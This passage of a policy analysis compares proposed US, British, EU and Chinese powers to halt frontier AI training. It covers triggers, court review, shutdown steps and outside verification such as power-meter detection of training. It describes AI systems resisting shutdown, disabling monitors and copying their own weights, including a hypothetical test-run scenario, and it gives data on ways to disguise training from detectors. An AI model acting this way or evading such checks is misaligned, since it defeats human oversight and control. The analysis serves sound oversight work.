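Lieu's bill gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of CISA after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Using it requires a determination that a "covered incident" "has occurred." Covered incidents include cases where a system resists a lawful instruction to shut down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, gains access to its own weights without permission, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. These count even if they cause no harm. Unintended conduct also counts if it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

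This trigger is easier to prove than the FRONTIER Act's because officials only have to show what a system did, not predict a disaster. But they could not act on even a very good prediction. The list of incidents does not include a test result showing that a model can design a pathogen.

Three features keep the bill away from most training runs:

- It excludes structured testing, where developers find most dangerous behaviour.
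- It covers only companies that make the technology available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in training has no customers.
- The actions it lists are stopping a system's inference (the running of a finished model), cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. It does not mention training.

Two things slightly narrow the last gap. The Secretary may order any action "proportionate" to the incident, not only those listed. Stopping inference would also interrupt reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to attempt its tasks. An order under this bill could in practice halt further training of a model that a company already sells, but it would not stop the pretraining of a new model.

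Homeland Security could close one of the other gaps by itself. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, so it could perhaps extend them to unreleased models. Only Congress could change the testing exclusion, which is part of the definition of an incident.

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, so a judge might consider the case on the first day.

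The 48-hour and five-day limits match an existing aviation rule. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and gets an answer within five days. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that can put the suspension on hold, decides those disputes, whereas under Lieu's bill the Secretary would review the Secretary's own decision.

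The bill sets no end date for an order. A company that lost its appeal would remain under the order until Homeland Security lifted it, no matter how long ago the incident was.

If Congress passed both House bills as written, they would conflict. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, so Homeland Security could not use the Kill Switch Act on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The department could reply that it was acting on an incident that had already happened. Officials would then be arguing during an emergency about who is in charge, a dispute the exclusivity clause is meant to prevent.

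| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A covered incident has occurred |
| What officials can stop | Development, deployment and internal use, in whole or part | Running systems and access to them |
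| Notice beforehand | Yes, unless there is no time | None required |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Review inside the department | Hearing decision within 30 days of a request | Answer within 5 days of a petition |
| Court review | After a final order, except on constitutional claims | From the first day, up to day 60 |
| Largest fine for disobeying | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |
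| Prison | Up to 10 years | None |

The fines alone might not deter a rich company. If a halt costs a developer $10 million a day, a fine of the same amount roughly doubles the price of disobeying, and a company about to overtake its rivals might accept that. The Kill Switch Act would also impose its fines only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, long after the emergency. The threat of prison for executives who wilfully defy an order is harder to treat as a business expense. The FRONTIER Act would also let the attorney general get a court injunction by showing that a company has violated an order or is about to.

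The FRONTIER Act should copy one requirement from Lieu's bill, which is that a company under an order must preserve the model's weights and its records. Otherwise, a developer could delete the checkpoint that raised the alarm and truthfully say that the danger was gone.

### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and California

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's halt power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." "Immediate danger" sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk, but the difference would depend on how the bills define these terms. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and civil penalties. Beyer said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text, so people can still influence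 how long an order lasts and when a court reviews it.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence from the government before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Because the model would stay unreleased while officials deliberate, a slow government would be much less dangerous than under an emergency order, where the model stays available until officials act. But approval before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, such as the Hugging Face break-in, so a licensing law still needs a separate power to halt unreleased models.

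California's own recommendations, published on November 18, call for baseline safety standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counts them among the proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. It objects that such proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and says companies should know what evidence triggers a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the concern about recognising a catastrophe, since before making a full finding the Secretary must use any test methods the department has published, but the Act does not require anyone to rehearse a halt.

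A state halt power might survive even the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and emergency orders are not among the subjects on which it displaces state law. A developer in San Francisco could then face separate halt decisions from California and the federal government. Having two authorities would be a useful safeguard if the federal government failed to act, but a nuisance if they disagreed about when a run could resume.

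### Should a judge decide first?

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would involve a judge before a halt instead of after it. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Politico published the draft on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

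AI safety advocates criticized the draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The June letter supports this view, because Commerce did not need a judge to take Fable offline. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

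Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models harder to block, but its experience in June also gives it a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. If Lutnick had needed a court order, he would have had to show a judge the evidence of the jailbreak, and the judge might well have found it too weak.

American safety law already includes both arrangements. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order miners out of the area, and the mine's operator can then appeal to an independent commission. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close it, so the Labor Department has to ask a judge for an order. A training run looks more like the factory when the only evidence is a disputed test result, and more like the mine when AI agents are already getting online.

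Even if the government had to go to court first, it could get a halt quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and under the ordinary rules it can last 14 days. Proof is the harder problem, because a party that wants such an order usually has to show that it is likely to win the case. A 10 percent chance of disaster can be enough to justify a short halt, but a government lawyer could not honestly tell the judge that a disaster was likely. A law that required court approval would therefore need to direct judges to grant a short halt on credible evidence of a serious risk, even if the disaster will probably not happen.

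Waiting for court review until after a final order has the opposite problem, since 45 days is far longer than the government needs to prepare a case. Federal surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for training runs would let the Secretary issue an order immediately and require the government to defend it before a judge within a week. The government could act as quickly as under the FRONTIER Act, but a mistaken order would end about five weeks sooner.

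### One test result under each proposal

Suppose that on a Thursday night, a developer tests a model that is still in reinforcement learning. The model disables the software monitoring it and copies its weights to a company server it was not supposed to reach. Nobody outside the company is harmed. Staff report this to the government, fix the security flaw and resume training on Friday morning. Officials think the run should stop for a few days while somebody finds out why the model did it.

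Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop the run that night, if someone could reach the Secretary. The preliminary determination would be harder. Evading a developer's control is on the bill's list of dangerous conduct, but the Secretary would still have to identify a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would be easy to argue if the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. If it was only average at hacking, the developer would have a good objection, but on these facts might have to wait until mid-January to put it to a judge.

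Nobody could use the AI Kill Switch Act to stop the run. The bill lists unauthorised access to weights and subversion of a monitor, but the model did both during a structured test and has no customers. The developer might not even have to report the incident.

Officials could use the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority only if an attempt that the company has already contained still counts as an "immediate danger." They would argue that it does, because the hole was a symptom and the cause is still unknown. The MONITOR Act's licensing rule would let them refuse to approve the model's release months later, but that would not affect Friday's training.

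An order under Anthropic's draft would take longer. If an independent evaluator finished an assessment on Friday and took the full 72 hours to report it, Commerce would receive the report on Monday and might reach a judge on Tuesday. Even then, the judge could block the model's "release or use," which may not include training it. If "use" covers internal use, the order could still keep the developer's own staff from using the model. California could do nothing yet, because its recommendations are not law.

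If the model had instead already been on sale and had done the same thing while working for a customer, Homeland Security could order the developer to shut down every running copy that night under the AI Kill Switch Act, without having to predict a disaster. Anthropic's draft would still require the government to convince a judge first.

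## Carrying out the halt and checking that it happened

A signed order has no practical effect until an engineer acts on it. If the developer cooperates, stopping the run is quick and easy, because engineers routinely stop and restart large training runs. It is harder to stop every other copy of the model that the order covers, and harder still to prove to an outsider that nobody has resumed the run elsewhere.

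### From the served order to a confirmed stop

In June 2026, Anthropic took about four and a half hours to switch off Fable and Mythos after Commerce's letter arrived. A developer that had prepared could probably stop a training run in under an hour. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The developer's contact checks that the order is genuine by calling a government number that both sides agreed on beforehand.
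2. The contact reaches an engineer who has permission to stop the run.
3. The engineer cuts the cluster's outside connections, if the model is running code or using tools.
4. The engineer saves a checkpoint.
5. The engineer stops the job and turns off any software that would restart it.
6. Staff shut down the other copies that the order covers and cancel the logins and passwords that gave access to them.
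7. Staff copy the logs and weights to storage that the team running the job cannot alter.
8. The developer confirms the stop to the government and lists what is still running.
9. Inspectors check.

If AI agents are already attacking another company, the engineer should cut the connection before anyone checks that the halt order is real. Otherwise, the engineer should take five minutes to check, since a competitor or a foreign government could gain a lot from a forged order. In 2021, Apple and Meta reportedly gave customer data to hackers who had faked emergency requests from the police.

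The second step could take the longest, because a legal order normally goes to a lawyer, who may not know which engineer is on call. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures and hold regular exercises. Having a lawyer practice finding the right engineer at 3 a.m. would cost almost nothing.

Saving a checkpoint takes little time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that each save took 18 to 32 seconds on a run with 504 chips. The engineers at first saved every 2.2 hours and later every 81.5 minutes, and they lost about an hour of training, on average, to each failure examined. Other developers save more often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions intervals of 30 minutes or 100 training steps, and describes a system that saves after every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead.

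Even stopping a run without first saving a new checkpoint costs little. If a cluster of 100,000 chips saves every 30 minutes, a sudden stop loses an average of 15 minutes of work, or 25,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $50,000. *Checkmate* (2025) uses cloud prices equivalent to nearly $9 per chip-hour, which would raise the loss to about $220,000. Both figures are small compared with the $14 million cost of leaving the chips idle during a 72-hour pause.

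An abrupt halt is unlikely to ruin a large training run, because large runs often stop abruptly anyway. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cluster of this size at Meta has a hardware or software failure every 18 minutes, and that restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes. Deliberate stops are common too. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months, mostly to change code or settings.

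Developers have built software that keeps a training run going when machines fail. ByteDance's system brings in spare machines and restarts the job automatically. Meta's newer method divides the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so if one group fails, the others continue without it. To halt a run, an engineer therefore has to cancel the job itself, because if they only switch off some machines, the run may continue or restart a few minutes later.

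Reinforcement learning takes more work to stop than pretraining. Besides the job that adjusts the parameters, it involves copies of the model attempting tasks and machines that run and test the programs those copies have written. Cancelling the training job may leave some of those programs running.

### How much to stop, and whether to delete it

Pausing a training run is nearly always better than deleting the model's weights. Deletion is irreversible and destroys evidence that investigators need to find the fault. Nobody could confirm that every copy was gone, either, because the weights fit on a portable drive. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the size Salpekar and colleagues mention, would take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The case for deletion is strongest when a thief is already inside the developer's network, but even then staff could encrypt the weights and move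 them to a machine with no network connection.

Stopping one run spares the other jobs on the same cluster, which might include medical research or a product that customers are using. But the developer could resume the run on another cluster from its latest checkpoint, so the order should cover the run and its checkpoints wherever they are, not just in one building. Stopping the whole cluster makes sense if staff no longer trust the software that starts and stops jobs, for example because an intruder has gained administrator control of it.

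### Developer, cloud provider or power supply

The government can halt a training run through the developer, the data centre's operator, or the power supply. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Speed | Reversibility | Collateral damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cancels the job | Minutes, once the right engineer has the order | Full, apart from a little lost work | Almost none | Needs a willing developer |
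| Cloud provider suspends the machines | Minutes to hours | High | Possibly the developer's other jobs and products | Useless if the developer owns the data centre |
| Site operator or utility cuts the power | Minutes to hours | Good, but some hardware may fail and restarting may take days | Everything in the building, and perhaps the local grid | Does not reach copies elsewhere |

A halt order should go to the developer first, because only its engineers can stop one job cleanly and leave the rest running. The cloud provider is the natural second choice, but it usually cannot see what each job is doing, so it might have to suspend far more than the order requires. It may also have a financial stake in the developer, as Amazon does in Anthropic.

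Cutting the power is a crude but dependable way to halt a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how governments could enforce international AI agreements, calls complete shutdown the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt. By its figures, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024) draw about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts. The largest sites draw several times that.

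A cluster of 100,000 chips spans several buildings, according to Salpekar and colleagues, and under Meta's method a training run could continue after a power cut in any building that still had electricity. Cutting only the grid supply would start the backup generators, so staff have to disconnect those too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, warns that unplugging a data centre also stops any important ordinary computing there. It recommends keeping AI and ordinary computing apart. Staff could unplug only the AI servers, but that takes longer.

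The utility also needs advance warning. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in northern Virginia dropped off the grid at once after a power line fault, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Losing one 100-megawatt site would disturb the grid much less, but a utility would still rather lower the load in stages.

Cutting the power works only while the model is in known data centres, a case that MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes as relatively straightforward. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined last resorts against a system that has spread around the world. It found that electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown and AI programs that hunt other AIs were all unlikely to work reliably.

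### Copies already running inside the company

The developer's staff may have loaded an earlier checkpoint onto other servers days before the halt, to write code, run experiments or test its abilities. This copy does not need the training cluster, so it keeps running when training stops. If the order covers internal use, somebody has to find all such copies.

The developer may not have a complete list of where the model is running. Researchers start experiments and forget about them, and automated tests load new checkpoints. A law could require large developers to keep a current inventory of where each frontier model is running. During the emergency, staff can find unlisted copies by blocking access to the stored weights, cancelling the credentials that let programs call the model, and seeing which programs fail. Staff also need to cancel credentials because agents may have collected some,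 as OpenAI's agents had the chance to do in July.

Shutting down internal copies could slow the investigation. Developers use AI models to monitor other models and to search logs too long for people to read. If the halted model does some of this work, the order should let staff move that work to an older model before they shut the halted one down, or exempt one isolated copy for a few hours.

### Services that depend on the model

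Customers notice when a halt stops deployment, but not when it stops only training. In June, organisations that had been using Mythos to defend their networks lost access to it for two weeks.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses need a second system that can take over immediately if the government shuts down the first. That is good advice, but customers have to test the replacement beforehand because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. If thousands of companies switch to it on the same night, its developer may run short of chips. A hospital or power company should be able to work for a while without any AI model.

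The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department would also have to consider requiring developers to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is the easiest substitute because it works in much the same way, but it may have the same fault.

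The bill would also require a company under an order to notify users "to the extent practicable." The notice may not reach everyone, since a hospital may use the model through a software supplier without knowing whose model it is. When the model is not causing the harm, an order could cut off ordinary users immediately and give hospitals and utilities a few hours to switch. MIRI's study recommends that power grids, stock markets and supply chains have their own fail-safes against cascading failures caused by AI. The same fail-safes would help if the AI they use were suddenly shut off.

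### How an outsider could check

A halt is easiest to verify when the cluster goes idle. The cluster's power use falls sharply and stays low, and cameras or thermal imaging can confirm that the machines are off. Utility records alone are not enough, because a site with its own generators can run without the grid.

But the developer would avoid most of the $14 million loss from an idle cluster if the government let it use the chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions. The power draw would then stay high, and inspectors would have to tell training apart from the permitted work.

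Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to detect training with a power meter outside the operator's control. In most large training runs, all the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. Power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Serving customers doesn't produce this steady rhythm. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers used a sonar technique for tracking a tone whose frequency changes.

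In simulations, their method recognised at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site doing no training would still cause about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined a whole day's readings into one verdict, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent per run.

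Of the eight ways they then tried to hide the rhythm, only one worked well, which was to vary the chips' workload widely from cycle to cycle. The best version hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. In a small experiment, training with this disguise also took 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. A developer defying a three-day halt would gain little, because it would be training at about half speed with a high chance of exposure.

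These results come from simulated power data. The method would miss training in which chips do not work in step, and a large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. Some permitted work, such as processing documents in bulk, may also look like training.

The detector could also miss the largest runs. It looks for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal training step on Meta's cluster takes about 20 seconds. Shorter cycles within each step might still be visible, and the researchers say a verifier could search for slower ones, but someone should test this on a real cluster before relying on it. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect too, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

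Other evidence can fill some of the gaps:

- Telemetry, the stream of readings from the chips themselves, arrives within seconds and can show which machines are busy. But it passes through the operator's systems. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which such readings identified training with 98 percent accuracy, falling to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest workloads when an operator disguised them.
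- Cloud records of data transfers might reveal a checkpoint going to another site. They miss data centres that the developer owns and accounts with other providers.
- Inspectors on site can read the list of active jobs, question engineers and look at the machines. They need hours to arrive, and they see only the buildings they visit.

A model that acts against its developer's intentions might try to evade a shutdown, which is another reason to use some evidence that doesn't pass through the developer's computers.

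Inspectors could check a random sample of servers rather than every one. A cluster of 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers if each holds eight chips, and checking them all at 30 seconds per server would take one person more than 100 hours. If 5 percent of the servers were still running, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to cover every building, and the inspectors have to choose it themselves.

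None of this would find a run that had moved to an unknown site. Satellites can usually spot a data centre above 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but one with 1,000 chips looks much like any building with large air conditioners. A developer with 1,000 chips could not continue a frontier run at close to full speed, but it could run copies of the model. Getting access to sites abroad is a separate problem.

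According to MIRI's study, data-centre inspections and continuous monitoring face no technological hurdles, but chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use still lack working prototypes. An emergency plan for 2027 should therefore rely on people, meters and records.

### Refusal, delay and partial compliance

If a developer refuses to halt a run, the threat of fines or prison may persuade it to comply, but the run continues in the meantime. The government would next go to the cloud provider to stop the run and, if that failed, cut the power. Before serving the order, officials should have the provider's after-hours phone number and know where each site's power connections are. If the developer owns the building, officials might need a court order and federal marshals to enter.

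Delay is more likely than refusal, because a company can say it is still working on the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm the shutdown only "as soon as practicable." An order should set deadlines in hours. For example, it could give the developer 15 minutes to acknowledge the order, an hour to stop the job and a day to list every other copy. If nobody acknowledged the order in time, officials would call the cloud provider without waiting for the second deadline. A developer that needs longer because stopping would endanger somebody should have to explain the danger.

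Partial compliance is the hardest violation to catch, and some of it will be accidental. The developer may cancel the main job but overlook a smaller one training a variant of the same model. It may call continued reinforcement learning "evaluation," or argue that fine-tuning (a short round of extra training for a particular purpose) doesn't count. The order can prevent many of these disputes by covering any job that changes the model's parameters, whatever the developer calls it.

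When it stops training, the developer could also give the government a digital fingerprint of the last checkpoint, a short code calculated from the file that would change if even one parameter did. Inspectors could use it later to confirm that nobody had altered the preserved file, and investigators could use it to confirm that they were testing the right model. It would not show whether someone had trained a copy elsewhere.

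The AI Kill Switch Act may be too lenient toward honest mistakes. It would not count a minor violation or technical defect as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but a company could also claim this exception for a forgotten copy of the halted model, which might then keep running for weeks after staff had found it.

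## Halts in other countries and across borders

American inspectors can check data centres in the United States but not in other countries, where a halt depends on the host government and its law. China could order a training run on its territory to stop immediately. Britain probably could too, although no minister has used the emergency law that would allow it. The European Union has been able to act against general-purpose AI models on its market since August 2026, but that power is poorly suited to stopping a model that has not been released.

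### Britain's emergency powers

In an emergency, British ministers can make temporary law without waiting for Parliament. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the king, on ministers' advice, issue emergency regulations. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or any secretary of state can make the regulations alone. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including banning a specified activity or confiscating property, so they could ban further training of a named model.

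The trigger is fairly strict. An emergency must be under way or about to occur. The term covers a situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The need must also be urgent, and ordinary law must be too slow or too weak. AI agents escaping from a British cluster and disabling hospitals would clearly qualify. A test result showing that a checkpoint could help a novice make a pathogen is a harder case, because a minister would have to argue that a model on a locked server already threatens serious damage.

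Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they last at most 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can also strike them down. A developer in Britain would get an outside check within about a week, whereas under the proposed FRONTIER Act an American developer might wait 45 days. The penalty for disobeying is light, at most three months in prison, but the regulations could also let officials take over the data centre.

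Ministers have never used Part 2. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they relied on public health law and a new act instead. The first minister to use Part 2 against an AI company would have no precedent to follow and would probably be acting overnight, which would worry government lawyers.

### COBR and the AI Security Institute

A serious warning would normally reach the prime minister through COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Its membership changes with the crisis, and the prime minister or another minister chairs it. COBR has no legal powers of its own, but it brings together the people who do, and one of them signs the order. A minister would not legally need the prime minister's approval but would almost certainly seek it, as an American cabinet secretary would seek the president's.

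British crisis management also relies on one department taking the lead, but the lead department for AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was recently disbanded. It housed the AI Security Institute, the government's team of model testers. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the disbandment had put the new government under pressure to clarify its AI strategy. Any emergency plan that names the old department needs correcting.

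The Institute can't order a halt. It tests models by agreement with their developers and depends on others' cooperation for information about incidents. An amendment that MPs debated in June would have required the government's cyber incident team to send the Institute technical details of incidents involving AI within 72 hours, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

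That bill would require the companies it regulates to report a qualifying incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would cover large data centres, but it deals with network security, so a dangerous test result would not count as an incident.

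### The amendment to switch off data centres

Sobel and eleven other MPs, from several parties, proposed adding a dedicated shutdown power to the same bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have given the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise a computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would also have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.

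The amendment's best feature was its requirement for practical preparation. Data centres used for training would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills, whereas none of the American bills requires drills.

The amendment was weaker on training itself. An emergency had to involve an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, and the amendment defined that phrase to cover only systems available to many people in Britain or to operators of essential services. An unreleased model would not fit that definition. Under this clause, the minister could have closed a whole data centre, including any training inside it, if a released model caused an emergency, but could have done nothing if a model still in training caused the same damage. Deleting the definition would have fixed much of the problem.

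The clause also gave operators a right to go to the High Court only over the minister's enforcement powers, which apply when an operator breaks the rules on equipment and drills. It had no similar provision for the original shutdown order, so an operator would have had to challenge that order through ordinary judicial review. Computer Weekly described the right more broadly, reporting that operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court and would get as much notice as possible.

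As of June 3, Parliament's website showed no decision on the amendment, and the Commons discussed it on June 16. It evidently failed, because peers were still asking for such a power in September. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) quotes them calling it a "vital safety net." The government rejected the request within about a week. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere.

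This argument is good when applied to a released model that anyone can reach from abroad, but much weaker against a power to stop machines physically in Britain, since switching them off would stop whatever they were doing. The government could reply that hardly any frontier training happens there. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Kelly (2026) reports a related objection in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

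The government did seek some new powers in its own amendment, tabled on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. The details depend on later regulations.

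Another part of the bill, which may matter more, would let the Secretary of State give regulated companies directions "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests," in the words of a government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). A minister might be able to use such a direction to make a data centre suspend a customer's job, at least if AI agents were attacking networks. The bill was not yet law in early December, and the Lords were due to consider it again on December 7.

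### The European Union's market power

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office does the work. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Four articles describe the route to a restriction:

1. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.
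2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
3. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code.
4. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can act without the panel if it learns of a danger some other way. It can also fine a developer that refuses its request up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million.

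The EU's powers under the AI Act are not suited to the first hours of an emergency. Article 93 has no special procedure for urgent cases, and it allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The Commission could move faster if its president wanted to, but a company that would comply only under threat of a fine might not have to pay one for weeks.

The larger problem is that the power applies to models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release, and a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never offered to anyone. The Commission would probably have had no power over the research prototype behind most of the damage in July 2026, even if OpenAI had been training it in Ireland.

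The Commission could counter that a developer who plans to sell the finished model in Europe already has duties during training, and that pausing the run is a reasonable way to reduce the risk. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks that may come from a model's "development," as well as from its sale or use, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins with its main pretraining run. The Commission would probably lose if the developer planned to keep the model for internal use.

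It could also threaten to restrict the models a developer already sells in Europe unless the developer paused training the next one. Commerce used export rules in a similarly indirect way in June. A court might well find such a restriction disproportionate, since the models on sale would not be the dangerous one. The developer could challenge the decision at the EU's General Court and ask the judges to suspend it in the meantime.

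The EU has no single head of government to order a halt. The Commission's president and commissioners would decide on an Article 93 measure. National leaders would coordinate through the Council, where the country holding the rotating presidency can activate a crisis arrangement called Integrated Political Crisis Response, which involves shared reports and meetings but no orders to companies. National security remains each country's responsibility, so if a training run in France became dangerous, the French government would have to stop it under French law.

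### China's emergency law

China has the broadest power of the three. Its Emergency Response Law, revised with effect from November 1, 2024, divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" incidents (threats to public order). A loss of control could count as an accident or a threat to public order. After an accident, the authorities can restrict the use of equipment, close sites and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. During a public-order incident, the police can also take control of equipment and of the electricity supply in an area. These powers apply whether or not a developer has released its model.

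Officials can also take precautions when they expect an emergency. The law requires measures to be proportionate to the likely harm, but it sets no time limit like Britain's 30 days. A developer is unlikely to get a court to lift an order.

China's ordinary AI rules would be less useful because the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt developers who do not offer their services to the public in China. The EU's definition leaves the same gap, but in China the emergency law can fill it.

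In China, local governments must respond first. They have to act immediately and report to the level above, skipping a level if necessary. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, directs the response to the most serious emergencies, but the Communist Party has the final say. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the national emergency plan in February 2025. It mentions AI security among the risks to prepare for but has no separate procedure for an AI emergency.

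The Cyberspace Administration of China would probably bring the matter to the leadership. It regulates AI services for the state and is also the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the American bills.

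The system's weak point is getting bad news to the central government. In January 2020, as COVID-19 spread through Wuhan, the city's mayor said on state television that a local government could release information about an outbreak only after receiving authorisation. An official whose city has paid for a data centre, and whose career depends on its success, may be slow to tell Beijing that something has gone wrong there. Although China could carry out a halt faster than the others, its leaders may take longer to learn that one is needed.

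| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | The king on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone if time is short | European Commission | Local governments, the police, the State Council |
| Trigger | Urgent threat of serious damage | Breach of the rules, or a risk across the EU | An emergency, or signs of one |
| Route to the top | Lead department, then COBR | AI Office, then commissioners; national leaders separately | Up through each level of government; the Party decides |
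| Reaches training? | Yes, if the threat is serious enough | Doubtful before release | Yes |
| Main limit | Seven days without Parliament's approval; 30 days in all | Courts; proportionality | Proportionality, weakly enforced |

### When one run crosses a border

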